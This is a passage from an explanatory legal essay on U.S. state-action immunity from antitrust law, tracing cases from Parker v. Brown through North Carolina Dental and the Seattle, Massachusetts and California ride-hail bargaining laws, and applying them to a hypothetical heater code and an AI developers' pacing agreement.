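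The opinion's treatment of the programme as the state's own act is its most contestable part, because growers took part in almost every stage. They could propose the programme, nominate the people who drafted it and vote it down. Stone replied that the vote was a condition the legislature had attached to its own regulation. The majority of growers did not impose its will on the minority by agreement, since the vote would have bound nobody without the statute.

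The same reasoning works against the heater makers. Without the minister's order, the four signatories would still be delaying new models and adding $50 to the price, because they had agreed among themselves to do so. Their case would be much closer to Parker if they had drafted a code, submitted it to a commission and kept competing until the commission adopted it. Asking the government for a rule that restrains trade is generally lawful in itself. In the Noerr case of 1961, the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that hurt the trucking industry.

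### What a state cannot do by permission

Stone also wrote that a state cannot protect a violation of the Sherman Act simply by authorising it or declaring it lawful. He cited Northern Securities v. United States (1904), in which the Court broke up a railroad combination even though its defenders argued that New Jersey's corporation law permitted the holding company. Stone added that Parker did not involve a state or city that had joined a private agreement to restrain trade.

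A legislature therefore can't protect the heater surcharge just by passing a law that lets heater makers agree on one. It could instead create a board that sets a surcharge and fines any maker who doesn't charge it. Either law might raise the price of a heater by $50, but under the second, officials decide the amount and are accountable for it.

Many cases fall between the two, and the Supreme Court spent the following decades deciding which of them counted as the state's own act.

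#### Lawyers' fees in Virginia

In 1971 the Goldfarbs, a married couple buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1% of the property's value, the minimum in the county bar association's published fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less. The county association was voluntary and couldn't punish anyone. But the Virginia State Bar, a state agency that every lawyer in Virginia had to join, had published an ethical opinion that a lawyer who habitually undercut the schedule would be presumed guilty of misconduct.

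A county bar association and the Virginia State Bar both claimed immunity and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). The county association said that the state's ethical rules had "prompted" its fee schedule. The Court held that the state, acting as sovereign, must compel the conduct, not merely prompt it. No Virginia statute mentioned lawyers' fees, and the state's highest court, which had the power to regulate lawyers, had told them not to let fee schedules control what they charged. The State Bar was a state agency, but this did not give it immunity, because it had used its disciplinary power to support what was essentially a private price agreement.

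Official status therefore does not make a body's decisions those of the state. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1978, when some cities that owned electric utilities claimed immunity, a federal appeals court held that a subordinate government body is not automatically exempt. A judge must ask whether the legislature contemplated the kind of restraint in question.

#### Free light bulbs in Michigan

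Unlike the defendants in Goldfarb, Detroit Edison, the only supplier of electricity in southeastern Michigan, was sued over a practice it was legally required to continue. Since 1886 the company or its predecessor had supplied its customers with light bulbs at no separate charge, and in 1972 it gave households more than 18 million of them. The state's utility commission had first approved the practice in 1916 as part of the company's tariff, its official schedule of rates and services. The company had to follow its tariff while it was in force, so it could not lawfully stop supplying the bulbs until the commission approved a new tariff. A druggist named Cantor, who sold light bulbs, sued, claiming that the company was using its electricity monopoly to shut out competing sellers.

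In Cantor the Supreme Court held that the commission's approval of Detroit Edison's free light bulb programme did not create immunity. The company had started the programme before the commission existed and could have ended it at any time by filing a different tariff. Other utilities in Michigan did not give away bulbs, and neither the legislature nor the commission had studied how the practice affected competition. The Court inferred that the state was neutral about it. The Court was willing to assume that punishing someone who had merely obeyed the state would be unfair, but Detroit Edison had written the tariff that required the programme.

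This distinction matters to an extended code. The four heater makers who wrote the surcharge and then obtained an order for it resemble Detroit Edison. Hallam, which opposed the surcharge and charged it only because the minister ordered it to, would have a much stronger fairness argument.

The justices agreed less about what Parker meant. Stevens and three colleagues read it as protecting only state officials, and pointed out that Stone had referred to official action 13 times in three pages. Chief Justice Burger joined most of the opinion but rejected that reading. Justice Stewart, dissenting with two others, objected that the reading reduced Parker to the claim that "Porter Brown sued the wrong parties". If Brown could have won by suing the growers who complied with the programme, the state's power to regulate them would have meant very little. Stewart's argument was more persuasive, though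 his own rule would have let any state agency create immunity by ordering a company to do what the company had proposed.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result for a different reason. He doubted that courts could separate the state's ideas from private ones, since "[e]very state enactment is initiated, in its way, by its beneficiaries." He preferred to weigh the harms and benefits of each state-backed restraint, giving considerable weight to the state's judgment about health or safety. Under that approach, a state-backed safety code could have been defended on safety grounds, a defense the Court denied to the private code in *Professional Engineers* two years later. No other justice joined his opinion.

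#### The Arizona bar examination

Edward Ronwin failed the Arizona bar examination in February 1974 and sued members of the committee that had graded it. The committee consisted of seven practising lawyers, who would compete with successful candidates for clients. It had announced a pass mark of 70, but decided which raw mark would count as 70 only after grading the papers. Ronwin alleged that it chose that raw mark to limit the number of new lawyers.

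In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three that Ronwin's antitrust suit over the grading of Arizona's bar examination should be dismissed without a trial. Arizona's highest court had written the examination rules and required the committee to file its grading formula 30 days in advance. The committee only recommended candidates, and the court itself admitted or rejected each one. The majority therefore treated the grading as the act of the Arizona court, which, like a legislature, counts as the sovereign when it makes rules for the profession. The majority saw no need to ask about clear articulation or active supervision, because in its view the state had acted directly.

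The dissenters in Hoover v. Ronwin thought the decision was too lenient toward the examiners. Justice Stevens noted in dissent that the committee's members came from a list of nominees supplied by the state bar association. California had similarly chosen its raisin committee from the growers' nominees, so the objection would apply to Parker too.

Hoover and Goldfarb differ in who made the final decision. In Virginia, nothing showed that the state's highest court had approved the opinions that gave the fee schedule its force, whereas no one could practise in Arizona until the court there had ruled on the application. But Hoover gives broad protection to the people who advise the state. The majority did not require proof that the Arizona judges had examined the pass mark or asked why the committee chose it. It feared that little of Parker would remain if plaintiffs could challenge a sovereign's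 decision by alleging a conspiracy among its advisers.

### Federal programmes and foreign courts

Because Parker rests on respect for the states, it does not protect competitors whose agreement has a federal agency's backing. Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can write exceptions to it, so a court considering a federal programme asks what Congress has enacted. Under Cantor, a federal regulatory statute implies an exemption only where the statute could not work without one, "and even then only to the minimum extent necessary." Parker would not cover the federal waiver that Amodei asked for, but it would at least be relevant if California or Texas adopted a pacing agreement as its own regulation.

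Parker does not bind courts abroad. American judges defer to California because of its place in the American constitutional system, and that is no reason for a European judge to excuse an agreement under Article 101.

Businesses did not at first know how far they could rely on Parker. In the 1940s, when Congress was considering the insurance bill that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the Justice Department argued that Parker already protected insurers to the extent that states regulated them. A Senate committee was not convinced. It said that the raisin programme in Parker conformed to a federal statute, or even supplemented it, and that state insurance regulation would not always do so.

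### The Commerce Clause

Even with immunity from the Sherman Act, the raisin programme still faced a constitutional challenge, because Brown had won in the lower court under the Commerce Clause. That clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts also read it as a limit on state regulation of that trade, even when Congress has not acted. Stone conceded that the programme had raised the price of raisins in other states and reduced shipments to them.

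Stone gave two reasons for upholding California's raisin programme. Under the older approach, a state could regulate goods before interstate trade in them began, and California controlled raisins when growers sold them to packers, whose plants were all inside the district. Stone did not want to rely on such a mechanical test, so he also weighed the state's interest against the nation's. He considered the raisin glut a local problem that urgently needed state action, and the programme did not discriminate against trade with other states.

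California's programme was also consistent with federal policy. Congress had authorised very similar programmes for other crops and wanted farm prices to rise to "parity", a level that would restore the purchasing power farmers had in an earlier period. Growers received $57.60 a ton for the 1940 crop, when parity was $80.41. Stone accepted that a federal raisin programme would override California's if the Secretary of Agriculture ordered one. He left open whether the state's programme would have been valid under the federal farm legislation without the department's cooperation. A state's own act can therefore be immune from the Sherman Act but still be overridden by another federal law.

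A state that adopted a pacing agreement would have a harder case than California had. Developers sell access to a model over the internet to customers in every state, so there is no obvious local stage at which a state could ban its release. A limit on training runs in data centres inside the state would fit the older test better. On the balance of interests, the state would struggle to describe a worldwide danger as a local problem. Unlike California in 1940, it also could not show that the federal government had helped to write the programme and lent money to support it.

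## Clear state policy and active state supervision

In Parker, California officials adopted and enforced the raisin programme, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide how much a state must do when private firms make the decisions. The justices explained in Goldfarb and Cantor why particular defendants had no immunity, but lawyers struggled to find a general rule in those opinions. In 1980 the Court settled on two conditions, both of which private parties must meet to have immunity. The first, clear articulation, requires the state to have plainly chosen to displace competition with regulation. The second, active supervision, requires state officials to review the substance of private decisions and to have the power to change or veto them.

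### California's wine prices

California required wine producers to file the prices at which wholesalers would resell their wine to retailers. If a producer set no price, its wholesalers had to post one, and a price that one wholesaler posted bound all the others in its part of the state. A wholesaler that charged less faced a fine or the loss of its licence. In July 1978 the state's alcohol department charged Midcal Aluminum, a wholesaler in southern California, with selling 27 cases of wine below the prices on the E. & J. Gallo Winery's schedule. Midcal admitted the sales and asked a state court to forbid the department to enforce the law.

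In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for Midcal, which had challenged a California law that let each producer dictate its wholesalers' prices. At that time the Court treated this practice, called resale price maintenance, as automatically illegal, though since 2007 it has applied the rule of reason. Congress had allowed states to authorise the practice in 1937 but withdrew that permission in 1975, so the liquor dealers' association defending the law had to rely on *Parker* and on the states' special constitutional powers over alcohol. The Court rejected both arguments.

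Justice Powell found that the law met the first condition because the legislature had openly chosen to permit resale price maintenance. The law failed the second because California punished discounters but did not set prices, review whether the filed prices were reasonable, regulate the terms of the contracts or monitor the market. Powell wrote that a state could not defeat the national policy in favour of competition by casting "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over a private price-fixing arrangement.

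The California Supreme Court had already struck down a similar law on spirits in 1978, citing evidence that five leading brands of gin had each sold for $4.89 a bottle in July 1976, and five leading Scotches for either $8.39 or $8.40. The state's alcohol department did not appeal its defeat over wine, but the dealers' association, which claimed more than 3,000 members, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

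Powell contrasted the wine law with a California law on car dealerships that the Court had upheld in 1978. An existing dealer could protest against a new rival nearby, and a state board then held a hearing. Private parties started the process under both laws, but only the car dealers needed an official's decision to get what they wanted. Powell added that states which ran the whole distribution of liquor themselves would be immune too.

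The heater makers would therefore gain no immunity if the minister fined anyone who left out the $50 surcharge but never checked what the tests cost. Heavier fines would not help, since California's scheme was denied immunity even though its penalties could put a wholesaler out of business.

New York's liquor law looked more like regulation, because the legislature had fixed the retailer's minimum mark-up at 12%. But a statutory formula does not amount to supervision if private firms choose the number that goes into it. Retailers had to calculate the minimum from a bottle price that wholesalers posted, and a wholesaler could post a high price while selling to retailers for less. If it posted $10 and sold the bottle for $8, the retailer still had to charge at least $11.20. One shop that undercut the minimum lost its licence for ten days and forfeited a $1,000 bond. New York's highest court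 found too little supervision for immunity, as a U.S. Department of Justice brief recounts, but upheld the law on other grounds. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by seven votes to two.

### How plainly a legislature must choose

After Goldfarb, many lawyers thought that only conduct the state had compelled could be immune. That reading put trucking companies in North Carolina, Georgia, Tennessee and Mississippi at risk. Public service commissions in those states set the rates for freight moving within the state, and the companies could form "rate bureaus" to propose rates jointly. Nobody had to join, and a member could submit its own proposal instead. The federal government sued two of the bureaus for price fixing in 1976.

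The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the bureaus in Southern Motor Carriers (1985). Powell, again writing for the majority, held that a state may permit a restraint without requiring it, as long as its intention is clear. He thought the states might want a voluntary system. Companies would share the cost of preparing proposals, and any company that thought the joint rate too high could seek a lower one to win customers. If only compelled conduct were immune, a state that wanted to protect its truckers would have to order them all to file together, which would leave less competition.

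Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justice White, replied that a state can hardly need price fixing if it lets every company opt out. He compared the system to a speed limit that each motorist could ignore. Stevens was probably right that the states did not need the bureaus, because the commissions could have judged truckers' rates one at a time, whereas the raisin programme would have collapsed if growers could have left it. The majority's rule still helps outsiders, since a state can protect a voluntary code without forcing anyone to join. A legislature could permit the heater makers to adopt their code and leave Hallam free to ignore it.

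Mississippi's legislature had not mentioned joint proposals. It had told its commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates, and the commission had encouraged the bureaus on its own initiative. The majority thought that was enough, because the legislature had clearly replaced market pricing with regulation and could leave the details to an agency. The commission could not have created the immunity alone. It therefore matters which kind of competition the legislature has displaced. A statute ordering a minister to set the price of heaters would probably support the surcharge, while one ordering her to keep heaters safe might support the testing delay but would be a weak basis for a uniform price increase.

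On the same day, the Court decided how explicit a legislature must be about competition. The city of Eau Claire, Wisconsin, owned the only sewage treatment plant available to four neighbouring towns. It refused to treat sewage from an area unless residents voted to join the city and used its collection pipes. The towns, which wanted to provide collection themselves, accused the city of using its monopoly on treatment to gain one on collection.

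In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Wisconsin statutes that let cities run sewage systems and choose the area they served, but did not mention competition. The Court unanimously held that the statutes were clear enough, because a city with power to refuse service would foreseeably use it in ways that reduced competition. Justice Powell wrote that no legislature could be expected to list every effect of a law. He distinguished an earlier case that Boulder, Colorado, had lost after relying on a general power to govern itself. Colorado had left Boulder to make its own policy on cable television, whereas Wisconsin had given its cities specific powers over sewage.

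Lower courts came to rely heavily on the word "foreseeable". Alexander Volokh, a law professor, explained in Emory Law's *Supreme Court finds antitrust laws apply to governments in Georgia case* (2013) that courts could find a policy "clearly articulated" even if no statute had stated it clearly, as long as the loss of competition was a foreseeable result.

Phoebe Putney Health System, in Albany, Georgia, ran the larger of the two hospitals in Dougherty County and wanted to buy the other. Together the hospitals had 86% of the market for acute hospital care among privately insured patients in six counties. The local hospital authority, a public body, already owned the larger hospital and leased it to Phoebe Putney for $1 a year. Under the proposed deal, the authority would buy the second hospital with money that Phoebe Putney controlled and lease it to Phoebe Putney, also for $1 a year. The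 authority approved the deal unanimously. The FTC and the State of Georgia sued to stop it.

The federal appeals court agreed that the purchase would substantially reduce competition but held that it was immune. Georgia had given hospital authorities the power to acquire hospitals, and the court reasoned that the legislature could have anticipated that some purchases would join competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc.* (2013). Justice Sotomayor wrote that Georgia had given the authorities the same general power to buy that any corporation has, which did not authorize them to make anticompetitive purchases.

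After Phoebe Putney, a loss of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power that the legislature granted (quoted in Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Reverses State Action Decision*, 2013). Eau Claire still passes this test, because using a power to refuse customers almost inevitably excludes someone. Sotomayor also repeated that "state-action immunity is disfavored", a view that, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Phoebe Putney*, the Court had often stated. The FTC won on immunity, but the hospitals in Albany had merged during the appeal, and in 2015 the agency settled without separating them because it thought Georgia's rules on hospital capacity prevented a separation.

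Under Phoebe Putney, an existing statute that grants only general powers would not be enough to shelter a code. A minister allowed to "enter into agreements" or "promote safety in household appliances" could use those powers without harming competition. The heater makers would need something much closer to a law telling her to approve industry codes that limit when makers may sell new models.

### From a surgeon in Oregon to dentists in North Carolina

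Since 1980, the Supreme Court has rejected more claims to immunity for lack of active supervision than for lack of a clearly articulated state policy. The Court developed the supervision requirement in cases about doctors, title insurers and dentists. The state had some role in each case, and the dispute was over how much its officials had actually done.

#### A review of one surgeon

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon. In the early 1970s he declined a partnership at the town's private clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic made up most of the medical staff at Astoria's only hospital. In 1981 one of the clinic's surgeons asked for a review of Patrick's right to practise there, and Patrick resigned before the reviewing committee could rule against him. He sued the clinic's partners, alleging that they had used the review to remove a competitor. A jury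 awarded him $650,000 on the antitrust claims, and the judge trebled the award.

In Patrick v. Burget (1988), clinic partners accused of using hospital peer review to exclude a competing surgeon claimed immunity because Oregon law required hospitals to review their doctors' competence. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 8–0. State officials could check that hospitals had review procedures, but none could overturn a particular decision to exclude a doctor. If Oregon's courts reviewed such decisions at all, they asked only whether the procedure was fair and whether some evidence supported the result, not whether the hospital was right. Justice Marshall wrote that officials must have, and use, the power to review private parties' particular anticompetitive acts and disapprove those that conflict with state policy.

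The partners also warned that doctors would refuse to judge one another's work if they risked treble damages. Marshall replied that this was a matter for Congress. Congress had passed a law in 1986 limiting damages for properly conducted medical reviews, but it came too late to help the Astoria doctors.

#### Rates that took effect by default

Title insurance protects the buyer of a property if somebody else turns out to have a claim to it. In several states the largest insurers belonged to rating bureaus that set uniform fees, including fees for searching and examining titles. The bureaus filed these fees with state insurance officials, and the fees took effect unless the officials objected within a set period. The FTC accused six insurers of price fixing, and the dispute that reached the Supreme Court concerned Connecticut, Wisconsin, Arizona and Montana.

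In both Southern Motor Carriers and FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance (1992), rates could take effect if state officials did nothing. The federal government had conceded in Southern Motor Carriers that the state commissions supervised the truckers' rates, but nobody made such a concession in Ticor. Officials in Wisconsin and Montana had checked some filings for arithmetic and others not at all. Montana let one filing take effect although the rating bureau had not supplied information that officials requested. In Wisconsin the bureau took seven years to supply missing information, and customers paid the filed rates in the meantime.

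The Court held by six votes to three that the insurers had no immunity in Wisconsin or Montana, and it sent the claims involving the other two states back for further review. Justice Kennedy held that firms which set prices subject only to a possible veto must show that officials took the steps needed to determine the details of the scheme, not just that they had the power to do so. He said the question was whether the prices resulted from deliberate state intervention or simply from the insurers' agreement, not how well the state regulated.

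The insurers appealed to respect for the states, as defendants in these cases usually do, but Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states filed a brief opposing them. They did not want light state oversight to legalise cartels unintentionally.

#### Dentists and teeth whitening

The last of these cases involved a body that was formally part of the state. North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners licensed dentists and could go to court to stop people practising without a licence. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. A dental hygienist and a member of the public held the other two seats.

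In the 2000s, people without dental licences began whitening teeth in salons and shopping centres for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, most of whose dentist members earned substantial fees from whitening. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the new competitors or their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, though state law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board also wrote to shopping centre operators. The unlicensed sellers left the market.

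In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the board needed active supervision and had none. Powell had suggested in a footnote to Town of Hallie that a state agency would probably not need supervision, because public bodies are less likely than private firms to serve their own interests. Kennedy limited that reasoning to bodies that competitors do not control. He wrote that an agency resembles a trade association with public power when a controlling number of its members are active participants in the market it regulates.

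The board could have obtained supervision by adopting a formal rule on teeth whitening, which would have needed a state commission's approval. It sent letters instead, and no state official reviewed them.

### Evidence that a supervisor decided

Kennedy took four requirements from the earlier cases. The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision as well as the procedure that produced it, have power to veto or modify the decision so that it accords with state policy, actually reach a decision, and not be an active participant in the market. Much else depends on the circumstances. Officials need not manage an agency's daily business, and a flexible review can be enough if it gives a realistic assurance that the decision promotes the state's policy and not merely the interests of the people who made it.

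State boards wanted a more definite standard for active supervision, so the FTC's staff published guidance in October 2015. Staff look for evidence that the supervisor obtained the necessary information, for example by collecting data, investigating the market, holding a hearing or inviting comments. They also look for an assessment of whether the proposal meets the standards the legislature set, and a written decision that approves, modifies or rejects the proposal and gives reasons. The supervisor must do all this before the restraint takes effect, so a later approval would not defeat a buyer's claim over earlier purchases.

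The staff also listed arrangements they considered insufficient. A state attorney general who regularly gives a board legal advice does not supervise it, because the board can ignore the advice. A health secretary who is a voting member of the board does not supervise it either, because the other members can outvote her. The guidance does not bind the courts or the commissioners, but a board that follows it will at least have records to show a judge.

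### Too few staff, interested experts and silence

Suppose the minister has two engineers, and the heater makers submit 400 test reports and cost estimates a year. If each takes 20 hours to check, the engineers have 8,000 hours of work, more than twice what two people can do. Even if the statute gives them every power that Patrick requires and they work hard, the landlord can sue over a surcharge they never examined. In Ticor, an appeals court had accepted state programmes that had staff, funding, adequate legal powers and some basic level of activity. Kennedy treated these as a starting point that could not replace a decision on the rates themselves.

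The usual remedy is to give officials fewer decisions to make or to hire more officials. A legislature could allow only one surcharge a year for the whole industry, or charge the makers a fee to cover the reviewers' salaries. Joint proposals can also help. Some of the trucking commissions said they could not function effectively without them, because they would have had too many separate company filings to examine. But the minister must then be more careful, because a mistake in one joint proposal will raise the price of every heater.

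An expert board creates the opposite problem, because its members know enough to judge the code but may profit from it. The Court did not define a "controlling number" of active market participants. FTC staff believe that such participants can control a board without a majority, for instance if they hold a veto or the other members traditionally defer to them. The staff also count a dentist who stops practising while serving on the board as an active participant, since she can return to her practice afterwards.

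Competitors regulate their own trades across much of the American economy. Rebecca Haw Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) found that about 85% of state occupational licensing boards were required to have a majority of members from the profession they regulated. A state can address this by giving the seats to people outside the profession or by making the board advisory. If the heater board only recommends a testing period, and the minister examines the engineering and chooses the period herself, the makers' presence on the board matters less. She still needs someone who understands gas burners and does not work for a company that sells them, and such a person would be harder to find for frontier AI.

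Hoover v. Ronwin, the Arizona bar examination case, removes this requirement only where the sovereign itself makes the final decision. A minister is not sovereign, so her approval of the heater code needs supporting evidence, which a statute passed by the legislature would not need.

An official's silence is risky for the makers even if she reviewed their code. Suppose the code takes effect after 30 days unless the minister objects, and on day 20 her engineers write a memorandum showing that tests cost about $50 a heater. She reads it and lets the period expire. Ticor does not rule out this procedure, because an official did examine the surcharge and the memorandum proves it. Without the memorandum, the makers would have only the expiry date, and a judge could not tell whether she had agreed or neglected to review the code. Signing the memorandum would take her a minute, so the makers have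 good reason to ask her to.

### Objections to the two conditions

Legislators may find the clear articulation requirement too demanding, because they rarely have federal antitrust law in mind when they write a statute. In Town of Hallie, Powell also worried that close inspection would draw federal judges into disputes over the meaning of state laws. On this view, Phoebe Putney made state government a little harder to run. But the legislature can fix this by adding a sentence to the statute, and legislators who would be embarrassed to write that sentence may not want the cartel. When the legislature makes its choice public, voters also know whom to blame if prices rise.

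Other critics think the requirement of a clear state policy is too easy to meet. John Shepard Wiley argued in *A Capture Theory of Antitrust Federalism* (1986) that producers often capture the legislature itself, so a clear statute may show only that they lobbied well. He wanted judges to strike down restraints that producers had obtained and that did not correct a substantial market failure. Merrick Garland replied in *Antitrust and State Action* (1987) that judges would then be reviewing the economic wisdom of state laws, as the Supreme Court did in the early twentieth century when it struck down limits on working hours. Courts have largely accepted Garland's view. Under *Midcal*, a state may adopt even an unwise restraint if it clearly states the policy and actively supervises the restraint.

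Frank Easterbrook argued in *Antitrust and the Economics of Federalism* (1983) that the supervision condition pushes a state that wants light regulation to regulate more heavily. He would have made immunity depend on whether the state's own residents bear the cost of the monopoly, because they can vote against it or move away, while people in other states can do neither. That test would have threatened California's raisin programme, since the state grew almost all the raisins Americans ate. The test is appealing for products sold nationwide, but judges would have to estimate how much of each price increase buyers in other states pay, whereas under Midcal they only need to find out what officials did.

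Basing a company's liability on what officials did may still be unfair. Justice O'Connor objected in Ticor that companies cannot make regulators do their jobs, and that a firm may follow a state's procedure exactly and later owe treble damages because an official did not read a file. As with Detroit Edison's tariff, the objection is weaker for companies that proposed the restraint, because they can keep setting their own prices until they have a reasoned decision. North Carolina's dentists could have waited for a ruling before sending the letters. Justice Kennedy added in the dentists' case that states may pay board members' legal costs and damages, and he left open whether members might sometimes be immune from damages.

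Einer Elhauge offered the most convincing defence of the two conditions in *The Scope of Antitrust Process* (1991). He argued that the cases make sense if antitrust law is meant to keep people with a financial interest in a restraint from deciding its terms. A politically accountable official without such an interest is allowed to choose a bad restraint, but an insurer is not allowed to choose even a good one for its competitors. This explains why Eau Claire needed no state supervision while the dentists did. His argument does not address an official who has no money in the industry but relies on it for information or hopes to work there next year. If she reads the file, writes her reasons and approves the $50 surcharge, the makers will probably have immunity. Whether her review helps buyers depends on how often officials like her reject such requests.

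## State laws that bind those who did not agree

From the 1930s until 1975, many American states let manufacturers enforce retail prices against shops that had never agreed to them. Since 2015, Seattle, Massachusetts and California have passed laws under which a pay agreement for ride-hail drivers binds drivers who opposed it and, in the two states, companies that voted against it. All of these laws extend an agreement to parties who did not accept it, and each raises the question of whether the government's action also protects those who did accept it from Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

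### One retailer's signature

"Fair-trade" laws let the producer of a branded article set its minimum retail price. A producer could sign a contract with each shop, but any shop that refused would undercut the others. State laws therefore commonly contained a non-signer clause, under which one retailer's price contract bound every retailer in the state that knew of it. A shop that sold below the contract price committed unfair competition, and anyone it harmed could sue.

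Schwegmann Brothers, a supermarket in New Orleans, refused to sign minimum-price agreements with the distillers Calvert and Seagram, although more than a hundred other Louisiana retailers had done so. *The Fair Trade Laws* (Mead, 1951), a Federal Trade Commission speech on the case, reports that the minimum for a fifth of a gallon of either whisky was $4.24, and that Schwegmann sold Calvert Reserve for $3.35 and Seagram for $3.51. The distillers obtained an injunction, and an appeals court upheld it.

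They relied on the Miller-Tydings Act of 1937, which exempted "contracts or agreements prescribing minimum prices for the resale" of branded goods where state law allowed them. They argued that Section 1 forbids only agreements, so if Schwegmann had made none, Section 1 did not apply to it, and the 1937 Act protected the contracts that the other shops had signed.

In Schwegmann v. Calvert (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress had exempted contracts, whereas binding a shop that refused to sign was "price-fixing by compulsion". He also argued that the Act still prohibited retailers from fixing prices with one another, and that a state that made them all charge the same price would produce the same result. California had added a non-signer clause to its law in 1933, yet Senator Tydings left one out of the bill he introduced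 three years later.

Louisiana's support did not help the distillers either. Douglas wrote that a state's authorisation of price fixing gives no immunity unless Congress approves. By that rule alone, the raisin programme in Parker would have lost its immunity, but Louisiana had done much less than California did for raisins. Its courts enforced whatever price a distiller chose, and no official had to consider whether $4.24 was reasonable. The Court later denied immunity to California's wine law for the same reason.

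If Congress exempted "agreements on the testing of heaters", the four heater makers that signed the agreement could keep their testing clause, but a court that followed Douglas would not let them use the exemption to force the clause on Hallam.

### Repair and repeal

Congress quickly reversed the result with the McGuire Act of 1952, which expressly exempted non-signer clauses. Until Schwegmann, people had thought the 1937 Act covered non-signers, according to the Third Circuit's decision in *Norman M. Morris Corporation v. Hess Brothers, Inc* (1957). The 1952 exemption applied whether the seller "is or is not a party to such a contract", as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson Distributors, Inc v. Eli Lilly Co* (1964). In that case the Court let Eli Lilly enforce its prices under Ohio's law against a drugstore chain that had refused to sign.

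Neither Act protected price agreements between competitors. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the country's largest drug wholesaler, which also made its own products and had fixed their resale prices with independent wholesalers that competed with it. The heater surcharge would also have failed, because the four makers are competitors.

In 1975 Congress repealed both exemptions, and non-signer clauses have had no federal protection since. By then courts in many states had struck down the clauses under state constitutions, often because the legislature had given private companies the power to set prices for others.

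The federal Constitution had been less of an obstacle. In 1936 the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's non-signer clause, partly because the retailer had chosen to buy branded goods knowing of the price restriction, and was using the producer's reputation to sell them. That reasoning does not extend to Hallam, which sells its own heaters under its own name. A minister who bound Hallam to its rivals' code would need a different justification, such as preventing explosions.

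### Seattle's ordinance

Ride-hail drivers usually work as independent contractors, so the law treats each driver as a separate business. Federal labour law gives employees, but not contractors, the right to form a union, and contractors who jointly demand higher pay risk a price-fixing claim. Seattle's 2015 ordinance tried to let drivers bargain collectively. OnLabor's *Ninth Circuit Puts the Brakes on Uber Unionization*, a labour-law blog commentary, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

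An organisation that won the support of a majority of a company's qualifying drivers became their exclusive representative. The company then had to bargain with it over pay and other terms, and an arbitrator could settle the terms if the talks failed. If a city official reviewed and approved the resulting agreement, it bound every driver who worked through that company, including those who had never wanted a representative.

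The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and in September 2017 it obtained an injunction that stopped the city from applying the ordinance during the appeal. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Washington, California and other western states, unanimously denied immunity in Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle (2018). Washington's statutes allowed cities to regulate taxis and other hired cars, including their rates, without antitrust liability. The judges read this as a power over the fares that passengers pay, and held that it did not show the legislature had contemplated drivers and companies bargaining over how to split the fare.

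The ordinance also failed the active supervision requirement because no Washington state official reviewed the agreements. In Town of Hallie, the city of Eau Claire had needed no supervision because the city itself had decided whom to serve. In Seattle, private parties would negotiate the terms, so the judges held that the state, not the city, had to supervise them.

This second holding is more debatable, because a city official who reads an agreement and can reject it does most of what the Supreme Court has asked of a supervisor. Fourteen states supported Seattle's request for a rehearing in a brief that the National Association of Attorneys General published as *US Chamber of Commerce v Seattle amicus brief 14 states* (2020). They took no position on drivers' bargaining, but argued the court had demanded too much detail from state statutes and too much state involvement in what cities do.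 States had earlier opposed immunity for the title insurers in Ticor, but in both cases they wanted to decide for themselves when immunity applied.

The judges rejected the companies' claim that federal labour law barred the ordinance, and they left the trial court to decide whether it conflicted with the Sherman Act now that immunity was unavailable. *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, the account by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which was on the winning side, describes the ordinance as unlawful unless the city could reconcile its price fixing with antitrust principles. The ruling would also affect a city that wanted to adopt an AI safety code. If San Francisco extended a pacing agreement by ordinance, the developers would need a clear California statute behind the ordinance to be immune, and probably state officials to review the terms.

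OnLabor thought that the judges had shown state governments how to pass such laws successfully. Two states have since tried.

### Massachusetts and California

In November 2024 Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* (Massachusetts Legislature). California followed with *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (California Legislature, 2025), or AB 1340, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to California Workplace Law Blog's *Assembly Bill 1340 California Gives Gig Drivers the Right to Organize* (2025). Both laws cover the whole ride-hail industry at once, whereas Seattle's ordinance covered one company at a time.

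| | Massachusetts Question 3 | California AB 1340 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start bargaining | A drivers' organisation that no company controls | The same, but the organisation or an affiliate must have five years of advocacy for drivers and experience of union bargaining |
| Support needed for drivers' contact details | 5% of active drivers | 10% of active drivers |
| Support needed to represent all drivers | 25%, or a majority of votes in an election | 30%, or a majority of votes in an election |
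| Drivers' approval of a deal | Majority of votes from drivers with at least 100 trips in the last quarter | The organisation's own procedure |
| Companies' approval of a deal | Their association, or at least two companies with 80% of rides | Companies with 80% of rides, including the two largest |
| Official who reviews it | Secretary of Labor | Public Employment Relations Board, after its general counsel's recommendation |
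| Time for review | Up to 30 days for comments, then 60 days | Normally 60 days for the general counsel, then 21 for the board |
| Longest term | Three years | Five years |

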